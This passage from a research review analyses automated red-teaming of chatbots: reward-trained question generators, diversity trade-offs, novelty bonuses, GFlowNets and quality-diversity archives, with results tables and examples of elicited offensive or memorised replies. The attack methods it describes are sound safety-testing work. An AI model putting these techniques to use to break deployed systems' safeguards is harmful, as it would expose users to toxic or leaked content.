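Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned generator and rewards each question with $-\ln(1-\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 at a probability of 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds as much reward as going from 0% to 90%, which favours questions that elicit offensive replies almost every time. The generator loses 3 points for an output without a question mark. The training objective weights the KL penalty by $\alpha$ and the reward by $1-\alpha$. Perez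 and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The penalty pulls the generator back towards its fine-tuned version, which already tends to ask questions that elicit failures, rather than towards the original pretrained model.

### Elicitation against diversity

The 500,000 zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). Perez and colleagues evaluated 2,598 questions from each method to match the number of conversation openers in BAD, a sample size that gives a margin of error of up to two percentage points.

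| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.1$ | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
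| Human adversaries (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Among the generated sets, those that elicited more failures were always less diverse. The appendix adds two diversity measures, the entropy of three-word sequences and the Zipf coefficient, which measures how steeply word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. Both put the six generated sets in the same order. However, all four measures are based on wording, so their agreement is little evidence of how many topics the questions cover.

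Diversity also fell unevenly. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the elicitation rate but raised Self-BLEU from 52 to 79. At 0.3, the generator mostly repeated one successful question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

That weakness had already appeared in the zero-shot results. Perez and colleagues sorted the roughly 18,000 failing zero-shot questions into 100 clusters by their average word embeddings. One cluster consists of invitations to act without consequences, including a question about becoming invisible. Other clusters ask about embarrassing moments or favourite things, and the chatbot answered those with vulgar or sexual remarks. A developer who read the clusters would have learned about the invisibility problem and several others without any reinforcement learning. The trained generator added a measure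 of how badly the chatbot handles that one weakness when many questions target it. Perez and colleagues consider varied test sets useful for coverage and concentrated ones useful for simulating hostile users.

They repeated zero-shot and few-shot generation with a smaller generator, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, against the same 280-billion-parameter chatbot. The results suggest that the trade-off may not always hold.

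| 7-billion-parameter generator | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Few-shot, $T = 1$ | 5.4% | 6.8% | 33.1 |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.1$ | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.01$ | 11.4% | 24.2% | 32.8 |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.001$ | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |

The small generator found failures at least as well as the large one, and its questions were more varied. Lowering $T$ tripled its elicitation rate compared with zero-shot and barely changed Self-BLEU. At $T = 0.001$, it elicited nearly as many offensive replies as the large generator did after reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.4$, with far less repetition. But over a third of its questions were now offensive themselves.

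### Comparison with human adversaries

Perez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 0.4$ matches the human adversaries in both difficulty and diversity. The two sets of questions have similar Self-BLEU scores, but the human set has a larger share of distinct three-word sequences (69% to 61%), and its entropy is higher than even that of the zero-shot questions.

The comparison of difficulty puts the humans at a disadvantage. They wrote their openers for other chatbots, and to start longer conversations. The sample in the paper's appendix has questions about immigration and Black Lives Matter, but also "Hello, how was work today?" The trained generator, by contrast, was trained against the same chatbot it was attacking. The same people would probably have done better than 11.7% if they had been able to probe Gopher and adapt.

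Perez and colleagues also checked whether the generator found anything the humans had missed. They listed the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that most strongly predicted offensiveness, and 37 of these do not occur in BAD. They made a similar list of 100 phrases from the generated questions, and 35 of these do not occur in anything the human adversaries wrote.

The list from the questions is better evidence than the list from the replies, because BAD contains the replies of other chatbots, and a phrase can be missing from those because the models had learned from different text. For example, Gopher often told a joke about a dyslexic man who walks into a bra, and the joke occurs 546 times in its training data. A new phrase is also only a rough sign of a new kind of failure, and a pool of 500,000 questions will contain many phrases that a smaller one lacks. Judging whether the generator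 or the humans covered more would also require counting the humans' phrases that the generator never wrote. The figures support the paper's more modest conclusion that generated and handwritten tests complement each other.

### Failures after inoffensive questions

Chatbots often respond to insults with insults, but people rarely open with an insult unless they are trying to provoke the chatbot. A developer who cares about ordinary users will therefore be more interested in failures that follow inoffensive questions.

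Perez and colleagues used the judge to classify the questions as well as the replies. In BAD the human adversary always speaks first, so the judge had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offence and flagged far too many questions. Putting "Hello" before each question made it the second message and cut the share flagged as offensive by a factor of 3.5. After this correction, the judge flagged 2.3% of the zero-shot questions as offensive, compared with up to 19% for reinforcement learning and 36% for the human adversaries.

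The paper also splits the replies by the kind of question that preceded them, and simple arithmetic on those splits gives the rates below. (Its text attributes the reinforcement learning split to $\alpha = 0.3$, but the parts only add up to the totals for $\alpha = 0.4$.)

| Source of questions | Offensive questions | Failure rate on inoffensive questions | Share of failures that follow inoffensive questions |
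|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.3% | 3.2% | 84% |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.1$ | 7.1% | 5.6% | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.5% | 10.1% | 63% |
| Human adversaries (BAD) | 35.6% | 4.8% | 26% |

Nearly three-quarters of the failures that the human adversaries caused followed an offensive question. When offensive questions are excluded, few-shot generation did slightly better than the humans and reinforcement learning did about twice as well. Even at $\alpha = 0.3$, 42% of the replies were offensive but only 19% of the questions were, so less than half of the failures can have followed an offensive question. The pretrained generator is therefore better than the human adversaries at finding failures that a well-meaning user could run into.

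The study doesn't show whether users would run into these failures, because it had no sample of real users' messages to compare with the zero-shot questions. Those questions are mostly about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, much like the lists of conversation starters that the prompt imitates. Some make little sense as questions to a chatbot, such as "What do you want to do on your honeymoon?" or "How long have you been on Steemit?" The 3.7% failure rate is for questions that people might ask each other, and the rate Gopher's users would have seen could be much higher or lower.

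Judge error adds to the uncertainty. The judge rated "If I told you that, I'd have to kill you" highly offensive as a reply to "What does your dream life look like?", though many people would take it as a stock joke. The paper prints dozens of flagged replies but gives no false-alarm rate for the full set. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable replies, about half of the 18,444 zero-shot failures would be false alarms. Reinforcement learning could make this worse because it rewards whatever the judge flags, including its mistakes.

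### Steering by prompt

The same questions can be used to test for another failure if the replies are judged differently. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to their 500,000 zero-shot questions for any run of 13 words that also occurs in Gopher's training data. They found 1,709 replies containing one. In 821 of these, the passage occurs only once in the training data, so a text does not have to be common for the chatbot to repeat it.

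For contact details, they changed the prompt to ask for questions about phone numbers, email addresses, home addresses or social security numbers, and generated 100,000 questions of each kind. A pattern match served as the judge and found phone numbers in 3,206 replies and email addresses in 11,683, but only one home address, apparently invented. Most of the matches were not leaks, since only 479 of the 2,790 distinct phone numbers occur in the training data. Some of those 479 were numbers for suicide helplines or hospitals that the chatbot gave in the wrong context, for example as its own number.

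The generator can also propose what to test. Given a list of 31 groups of people, it wrote thousands more, along with question templates to fill with their names. The chatbot spoke more offensively about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. Some of the proposed groups, such as "Gnomes", were useless, and Perez and colleagues recommend the method only for finding candidates that a person then reviews.

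### Whole conversations

A single question can't show how a chatbot behaves as a conversation goes on. Perez and colleagues therefore let generator and target take turns for up to eight messages each. They produced 4,000 conversations with each of four methods:

- In the zero-shot version, the generator's prompt introduces a conversation in which the user "tries to subtly provoke Gopher" into toxic remarks without being too toxic themselves.
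- The conditional version uses the same prompt, but the conversation opens with one of the earlier zero-shot questions.
- The few-shot version adds two example conversations, drawn from 85 in BAD in which the chatbot gave at least seven offensive replies.
- For comparison, a non-adversarial version writes both sides of the conversation from the chatbot's ordinary prompt.

With all three adversarial methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. A test that stops after one reply would miss these later failures. The user's messages did not need to be offensive to elicit offensive replies. In one conversation, the user says that a test at school was too easy, and the chatbot calls them dumb and later threatens to report them to the dean. The judge flagged most of the chatbot's replies and none of the user's messages.

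With every method, the more of the earlier replies were offensive, the more likely the next one was to be offensive too. Perez and colleagues infer that a system should end an offensive conversation as early as possible.

Their data fit that advice but don't establish it, because some conversations are more prone to offensive replies from the start. Suppose that each reply has a 2% chance of being offensive in 90% of conversations and a 50% chance in the other 10%, and that no reply influences the next. The overall chance of an offensive reply is then about 7%, but it is 37% after one offensive reply and 49% after two in a row. These chances rise only because an offensive reply makes it more likely that the conversation is among the bad 10%. It is still plausible that offensive replies lead to more of them, since the chatbot continues a text that includes its own insults. One could measure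 this effect by replacing the first offensive reply with a polite one and letting the conversation continue.

### Repeats on other targets

All of these results come from one target, which was not trained to refuse anything, and the counts of offensive replies depend on one judge. Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) later checked some of the results in *No Offense Taken*, rebuilding the procedure with smaller public models and trying different targets and judges.

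Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) provide the closest numerical replication in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. They used two public pretrained models, Bloom and OPT-66B, to generate large pools of zero-shot questions, and the smaller OPT-1.3B for few-shot generation and supervised fine-tuning. The target was BlenderBot-3B, a public chatbot, and each method got 20,000 attempts.

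| Method | Bloom pool: failures | Bloom pool: Self-BLEU | OPT pool: failures | OPT pool: Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.8% | 51.6 | 4.2% | 47.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.4% | 49.6 | 33.4% | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.0% | 58.9 | 41.9% | 55.4 |

The methods rank in the same order as in Perez and colleagues' experiments, but with much larger gains over zero-shot. The Self-BLEU values are not comparable, because Lee and colleagues compute theirs only over failing questions and with sequences of up to two words. Few-shot generation again reduced diversity little or not at all, while fine-tuning on failures reduced it considerably. The same pattern held when Lee and colleagues started from human-written BAD messages and attacked two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. The choice of pretrained model also matters a lot. With identical targets and judges, OPT's zero-shot questions caused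 failures five times as often as Bloom's.

The finding about offensive questions also held. When Lee and colleagues allowed only inoffensive questions, the rates on the Bloom pool fell from 7.4% to 3.3% for few-shot generation and from 12.0% to 5.4% for fine-tuning. Zero-shot generation fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%. More than half of the rate for each of the two stronger methods therefore depended on offensive questions. The offensiveness scores of questions and replies were also correlated, at 0.24 in the Bloom pool and 0.46 in the OPT pool. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, since the judge was given the question and reply as one text.

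Lee and colleagues object that few-shot generation and fine-tuning both need the target's replies to the whole zero-shot pool before they can start, which is expensive when the developer pays for each reply. Their alternative fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to pick the most promising question from the pool, and replaces a few words in that question. On the Bloom pool, it caused failures in 41% of attempts with a Self-BLEU of 46, beating fine-tuning on both failure rate and diversity.

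Reward-trained generators still collapse against newer targets, which have been trained to refuse. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected a target's replies to a large set of prompts and used them to fine-tune the pretrained Llama-3.1 8B to generate a prompt from its reply. They then trained this generator on pairs of its own prompts, raising the probability of the one that better elicited the desired reply. In a test on ordinary web text, this second stage improved elicitation but cut the entropy of the prompts from 0.90 to 0.40. In some runs, the generator learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the desired text.

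The second stage helped more with some failures than with others. For 50 harmful requests to a Llama model, it raised the success rate from 42% to 98%. The rate rose only from 82% to 84% for getting the target to endorse false beliefs, and from 76% to 81% for eliciting behaviours that resemble symptoms in a psychiatric manual. Reward training seems to help most where the target has learned to resist. These rates are not comparable with the 3.7%, because Li and colleagues drew 25 candidate prompts for each goal and kept the most promising one.

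*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) describes a close parallel to the invisibility questions. Its reward-trained generators tended to settle on a single pattern, such as a message containing "That's wrong!" that worked 51.6% of the time. Generators trained on different examples settled on different patterns, so a tester can recover some variety by training several this way.

In contrast to these results, Padmakumar and colleagues found that the more successful of the generators they trained from Qwen3-8B also produced more diverse attacks. This is likely because each attack had to serve a stated goal, and a generator can't serve many different goals by repeating one question. Perez and colleagues' generator had only one goal, to draw an offensive reply.

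### Pretrained generators since 2025

Pretrained models are still commonly used to build generators. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) starts with Qwen2.5-1.5B but fine-tunes it on collections of harmful requests before any reward training. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a pretrained diffusion language model, without further training, to fill in a prompt that fits a chosen reply. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) is closer to the original zero-shot method because it has pretrained models continue real chat logs, though it aims to imitate users rather than find failures.

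Perez and colleagues also argued for using the target as its own generator, because a model is likely to generate questions about things it has memorised. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in models, returns to this idea with a tool that has the target write the user's messages, in case they reveal behaviours it conceals as an assistant.

One practical reason to prefer a pretrained model over an assistant for generating test cases is variety. *BARE* (2025) compared the pretrained and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-70B for generating synthetic training data. The pretrained version's output was almost always more diverse, even though it sampled at a lower temperature, and prompting the assistant for variety did not generally close the gap. However, the pretrained version was worse at following complex instructions, and on one dataset it copied phrases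 from its examples. The study did not look for failures in a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence for using pretrained generators in red-teaming.

The other reason to use a pretrained model is that assistants may refuse to write hostile tests. *AutoRed* (2025) gave several assistants the same 50,000-item dataset to turn into adversarial instructions and counted the instructions that passed a quality filter. Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 4,512 and Llama3-8B-Instruct produced none, probably because of its stronger safety training. The comparison did not include a pretrained model.

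None of these newer studies repeats the zero-shot experiment, with a short prompt and no training, on a current assistant. A chatbot trained to refuse would presumably fail on far fewer than 3.7% of everyday questions, leaving the few-shot and fine-tuning methods fewer failures to learn from.

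## Experiments with generators rewarded for failures and for variety

Reinforcement learning can make progress even against a target that rarely fails, because it reinforces each test case that elicits a failure. The usual drawback is mode collapse, as with the 2022 generator that kept asking about being invisible. Later studies try to keep the high rate of elicited failures while avoiding mode collapse.

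### How a reward for failures narrows the generator

In each training round, the generator writes a batch of test cases, the judge scores the replies, and an update raises the probability of the cases that scored above average. Those cases appear more often in the next batch and their probability rises again, so small differences in score compound. Even if two test cases are equally good, the one that happens to come up first can crowd out the other.

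The KL penalty limits this. Let $g_0$ be the generator before training, $R(x)$ the average score of the replies to test case $x$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The generator with the highest reward after the penalty is

$$g(x) \propto g_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose two questions start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.6. At $\beta = 0.3$, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.03$, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the generator almost never produces the other. A larger $\beta$ preserves variety, but only by keeping the generator close to its starting model, which may be bad at finding failures.

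Hong and colleagues tried several penalty weights, and none gave both a high rate of toxic replies and varied test cases. Training at a temperature of 2.0 instead of 0.7 added some variety, but far less than their proposed method did. They point out that neither the reward nor the penalty encourages the generator to write something it hasn't written before.

### A bonus for novelty

Their method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, adds that reason to the reward. It compares each new test case with all those the generator has written so far in training, once by wording (Self-BLEU) and once by meaning (cosine similarity of embeddings), and pays more for less similar cases. It also adds a small bonus for randomness. With a single novelty term $N(x)$ of weight $\lambda$, the score is

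$$R(x) + \lambda N(x).$$

An invented example shows how much depends on $\lambda$. A question the generator has asked many times scores 0.9 for harm and 0 for novelty. A new question scores 0.6 for harm and 0.5 for novelty. A third question is more novel but almost harmless, with scores of 0.05 for harm and 0.9 for novelty.

| Question | Total at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Total at $\lambda = 1$ | Total at $\lambda = 2$ |
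|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated (harm 0.9, novelty 0) | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New (harm 0.6, novelty 0.5) | 0.85 | **1.10** | 1.60 |
| New but harmless (harm 0.05, novelty 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.95 | **1.85** |

The new harmful question scores higher than the repeated one only if $0.6 + 0.5\lambda > 0.9$, which means a $\lambda$ above 0.6. Above about 1.4, the harmless question scores highest, and the generator learns to write new questions that elicit no failures. The new harmful question's advantage is also temporary, because its novelty falls to 0 once the generator has repeated it often enough, and the generator then has to find another.

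Hong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model (137 million parameters) this way against three small targets: GPT-2 itself, a GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B. They used a hate-speech classifier to judge the replies. They compared the generator with zero-shot and few-shot generation, and with generators rewarded either for failures alone or for both failures and varied replies from the target. When the task was to extend film reviews so that GPT-2 continued them with toxic text, the generator trained with the novelty bonus matched the other reward-trained generators on toxic replies and produced clearly more varied test cases. Against the two instruction-following targets, it also drew more toxic replies than the baselines. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring more helps with those targets because their failures are harder to find.

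The researchers then attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, and reported 196 prompts that elicited toxic replies. The four examples in the paper cast doubt on that number. In one, the target tells a user that a medical career is unrealistic because the user is a language model, and the judge gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The other three replies are equally confused but not hateful. A generator with a novelty bonus is still rewarded when its judge scores a reply as toxic, so it can collect a varied set of replies that the judge has misclassified.

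### Failure as a threshold

The right $\lambda$ depends on the target. If a more robust target lowers all the harm scores, the same novelty bonus makes up more of the total reward, and the generator may drift towards test cases that are novel but harmless. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *DiveR-CT* that the elicitation rate of curiosity-driven red-teaming with its default weights fell sharply against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

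Their alternative trains the generator to maximise novelty, on the condition that the average harm score of its test cases reaches a chosen threshold. Training raises the weight on harm while the average is too low and reduces it once the average is high enough. With a threshold of 0.5, the questions in the example that scored 0.9 and 0.6 would both be good enough, so the generator would be rewarded more for whichever was more novel. Zhao and colleagues argue that the difference between two such scores means little, because a classifier's score often reflects its confidence and people might rank the replies differently. The condition applies only to the average, so the generator can still write some harmless cases if others make up for them.

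Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty term. Hong and colleagues compare a new test case with the average of all earlier ones. After 10,000 cases, one more repetition barely moves that average, so a generator can find an unusual question and keep asking it. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each case with only the 16 most similar earlier ones. After 16 repetitions, all 16 are copies, and the novelty score is at its minimum.

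The main experiment used an instruction-following GPT-2 as the target and counted a reply as a failure if the judge's probability exceeded 50%. Zhao and colleagues ran each method three times and adjusted the older method's weights to compare the two at similar elicitation rates. They measured diversity only among successful test cases. In all three diversity columns below, higher values mean more diversity.

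| Method | Elicitation rate | Wording (from Self-BLEU) | Meaning (mean distance) | Meaning (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for failures alone | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Novelty bonus | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Novelty bonus | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
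| Novelty bonus | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Most of the gain in diversity comes from adding any reward for novelty. The novelty bonus lowers the elicitation rate by less than two percentage points and raises the Vendi score more than sevenfold. DiveR-CT improves on this diversity at every elicitation level, though some of the gaps are small. At the highest elicitation rate, the difference in mean distance (0.360 against 0.378) is within the reported spread of 0.024 and 0.012, while the difference in Vendi score is well outside it. Lowering DiveR-CT's elicitation rate from 87% to 49% raises its Vendi score only from 0.110 to 0.128.

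Zero-shot generation has a Vendi score of only 0.010, but this is a poor measure of its variety because the score covers only the 0.1% of its cases that succeeded.

One of the paper's checks also shows that training on one diversity measure can improve that measure while others get worse. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the 16 nearest neighbours with the full history, mean distance, the quantity that version rewards, rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other three diversity measures got worse.

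To test whether the generators had just learned to exploit the judge's quirks, Zhao and colleagues scored the replies again with a second classifier. The generator rewarded only for failures lost far more of its apparent successes than DiveR-CT did. This fits the idea that a threshold removes the incentive to raise the judge's score beyond it. However, the second classifier comes from a Danish-language project, so it is an odd choice for checking English replies.

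### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the goal of training rather than adding terms to the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the outputs with the highest reward. A GFlowNet learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$g(x) = \frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'} R(x')}.$$

If one question scores 0.9 and nine others each score 0.6, a generator trained only to maximise the score would end up generating only the first. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would generate it 14% of the time and each of the others about 10%.

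This preserves alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee a variety of topics. A request with a hundred effective phrasings gets a hundred times the probability of a request with only one. Zhao and colleagues also object that in practice the method starts from a collection of handwritten attacks, about 3,000 in the study they discuss, and that nothing in the objective rewards searching for kinds of attack that the collection lacks.

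In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied the method in English and Turkish. The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, the target was Gemma3-4B, and the judge was Qwen3Guard-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe text. They fine-tuned the generator on a collection of attacks, trained it as a GFlowNet, then fine-tuned it again on its own highest-scoring outputs. They sent each test case to the target five times and counted it as successful if the average toxicity score of the five replies was above 0.5. They measured diversity by the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of test cases, successful or not.

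| Training | Mean similarity (lower is more diverse) | Mean toxicity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning only | 0.62 | 0.14 | 8% |
| All three steps | 0.54 | 0.71 | 79% |

Success rose almost tenfold while the test cases became more varied. The comparison doesn't show that the GFlowNet was responsible, because it has no generator trained with an ordinary reward for failures and doesn't separate the second step from the third. Fine-tuning on successes made test cases less varied in the 2022 experiments, so the GFlowNet step may have added more variety than the final figure suggests, but that is a guess. The fine-tuned baseline was also easy to beat on variety. Ozcam and colleagues describe the original collection as mostly hate speech with many near-duplicates. They removed similar entries, leaving 2,500, and added 600 attacks of other kinds. This expanded version improved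 the results in both languages.

Ozcam and colleagues also tested whether the attacks still worked on Gemma3-12B, a larger target that the generator had not trained against. The English generator kept its high success rate, but the Turkish one lost much of its success. They attribute this to the Turkish attacks being more similar to one another. That is plausible, since a narrow generator depends on a few weaknesses that the larger model may not share, but generators in two languages differ in many other ways that could also explain the drop. Switching the judge to Llama Guard 3 led to more successful but less varied attacks in Turkish, and to less successful but more varied attacks in English.

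### An archive of topics and styles

Two attacks can have distant embeddings even if they ask for the same thing in the same way. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines variety by a grid of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy or elections, by 11 styles of attack, such as role play or slang. The task is to fill each of the 154 cells with a successful test case.

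Their method tells the generator which cell to aim for and rewards it for hitting that cell. For category $c$ and style $s$, the reward is

$$R(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\;p(s \mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\big],$$

where the first two factors are classifiers' estimates that the exchange belongs to the category and the prompt to the style, and here $r$ is a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A highly toxic reply with a score of 0.9 earns only 0.36 if those estimates are 0.8 and 0.5. Repeating one effective attack is therefore useless in most cells. Wang and colleagues train four generators at once, each responsible for some of the styles, and periodically reassign the styles to the generators that use them most. The underlying training algorithm is a GFlowNet. Its store of past attacks has a separate compartment for each cell, so that successes in easy cells can't push out the few from hard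 ones.

The evaluation puts the best test case for each cell into the grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a test case. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the toxicity scores of all the cells, so its maximum is 154. Llama Guard 3 judged toxicity and category, and GPT-4.1 judged style. The table shows the results for several baselines on two targets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Llama-3.1-8B: coverage | Gemma-2-9B: score | Gemma-2-9B: coverage |
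|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.2 | 60% | 51.9 | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, with the cell named in the prompt | 64.0 | 75% | 66.3 | 83% |
| Reward for failures | 64.2 | 58% | 63.9 | 58% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 | 40% | 53.2 | 66% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 | 58% | 74.8 | 82% |

Rewarding fine-tuned generators for failures made them more harmful but did not increase their coverage. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average toxicity of about 0.72 for these generators, compared with 0.56 and 0.49 for fine-tuning alone. On Gemma, their coverage was 11 percentage points lower. Naming the cell in the prompt raised coverage by about 15 points on both targets without any reinforcement learning, and left the average toxicity of a filled cell almost unchanged. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming also fill an archive, but they rewrite existing prompts and don't train a generator.

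Wang and colleagues report that the full method improves the quality-diversity score by 26% and coverage by 28% over earlier methods. In their smaller experiment on GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, the full method did best, an ordinary GFlowNet came second, and a plain reward for failures did worst. Ozcam and colleagues' experiment lacked this comparison, though it also used different targets and measures.

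The new method has an advantage in the comparisons with a plain reward and an ordinary GFlowNet, because only it trains on the grid used to measure success. Coverage also requires no minimum toxicity, so a cell counts as covered even if its best test case drew a fairly safe reply. Classifier mistakes inflate coverage too, since a test case whose style is misjudged can fill a cell that no real attack has reached. Even a full grid can't reveal failures outside the 14 categories.

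### Variety written into the prompt

The gain from naming a cell suggests that the generator's instructions can supply some of the variety. Padmakumar and colleagues extend this idea by having a large model propose 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request for each goal, such as writing malware. Each prompt to the generator combines the goal with one example and one disguise. They then train the generator, Qwen3-8B, on more than 36,000 such prompts with a reward for success. In most of their experiments, the reward has no variety term.

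They tested the generator against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. On goals from training, a large model judged the replies by a written checklist, and the best generator succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 33.9% for Qwen3-8B before training. On new goals, detectors from garak, a public testing tool, judged the replies, mostly by looking for fixed patterns. The same generator succeeded 29.4% of the time on these goals, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model. A generator trained against Qwen3-8B did better, at 37.8%. Part of the drop from 85% must be due to the change of judge, since the untrained model's rate fell too. But training multiplied the success rate by 2.5 on training goals and by only 1.4 on new ones, so much of what the generator learned did not carry over.

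The untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained generators, as measured by the mean cosine similarity between successful attacks on the same goal. But among the trained generators, success and diversity rose together.

Both findings make sense if the variety comes largely from the prompts. A generator that succeeds with most combinations of example and disguise will have a wide range of successful attacks, while a weaker one succeeds only with the easy combinations. Higher success would then raise measured diversity even if the generator's own writing became no more varied. The untrained model succeeded less often, which should have lowered its measured diversity, yet it was still slightly more diverse. This suggests that training narrowed the writing itself. Comparing the models only on prompts where both succeeded would separate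 the two effects. All the results come from single runs, so small differences in diversity may be due to chance.

Adding a variety term gave mixed results. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded attacks for being unlike a fixed set of attacks by the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly reduced success on familiar goals but improved success on new ones, and the successful attacks were more diverse than the untrained model's. In the configuration that had worked best without the term, training collapsed, and the generator almost never succeeded. They couldn't explain the collapse and suggest more tuning. It may have happened because the two rewards had equal weight and an attack can be very unlike the reference set without working, like the harmless question in the novelty example. Because the reference set is fixed, repeating an attack also does not reduce its bonus, as it would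 with Hong and colleagues' growing history.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that can use tools such as email or web search, and it also plans for variety before training for success. A model lists the specific harms that an agent's tools make possible. It then writes test cases for each harm one at a time, and is shown the earlier ones and told to make each new one different. The resulting test cases had about 2.5 times the diversity of harmful outcomes and twice the diversity of tool sequences of the baselines.

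A second generator rewrites these cases to make them more effective. It is rewarded for success and for keeping the original harm, intent and sequence of tools, so its reward falls if it turns every case into the same attack. Training more than doubled the success rate of Qwen3-8B, raising it above that of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

### Loss of diversity over a training run

Most of these studies compare finished generators. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured diversity after every update, while the target was learning to resist. Tava wanted to reproduce a loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year.

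The generator was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target was Phi-4-mini. In each round, the generator was updated twice, with a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, and the target was then trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. The KL penalty was weak, and the reward did not encourage variety. A classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, judged the attacks.

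After each update, the generator wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. Tava measured the average cosine distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the same figure for the untrained generator, so a ratio of 0.75 means that a quarter of the original spread has been lost. Before training, Tava decided that diversity would count as lost if the ratio's whole 95% interval lay below 0.75 while the attacks remained valid and effective. Tava measured success against the original target so that the target's growing resistance would not be mistaken for a change in the generator.

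| Round | Run | Diversity retained (95% interval) | Success on first attempt, untrained to trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 4% to 42% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0% to 4% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0% to 35% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 4% to 92% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0% to 38% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0% to 58% |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% to 85% |
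| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% to 58% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% to 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12, although run 1 missed it at round 8 by only 0.004. Diversity declined unevenly, first rising in two of the runs, to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two updates in run 2. In run 1, it later rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. A tester who measured diversity only once, early in training, could have concluded that the reward increased it.

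The final intervals probably make the finding look stronger than it is. Tava decided to stop at round 12 partly for budget reasons, but had already seen that the intervals at the 22nd of 24 updates were below 0.75 in every run. When a measure fluctuates this much, stopping at a low point exaggerates the decline. The intervals also account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests, and all three runs used the same 26 requests.

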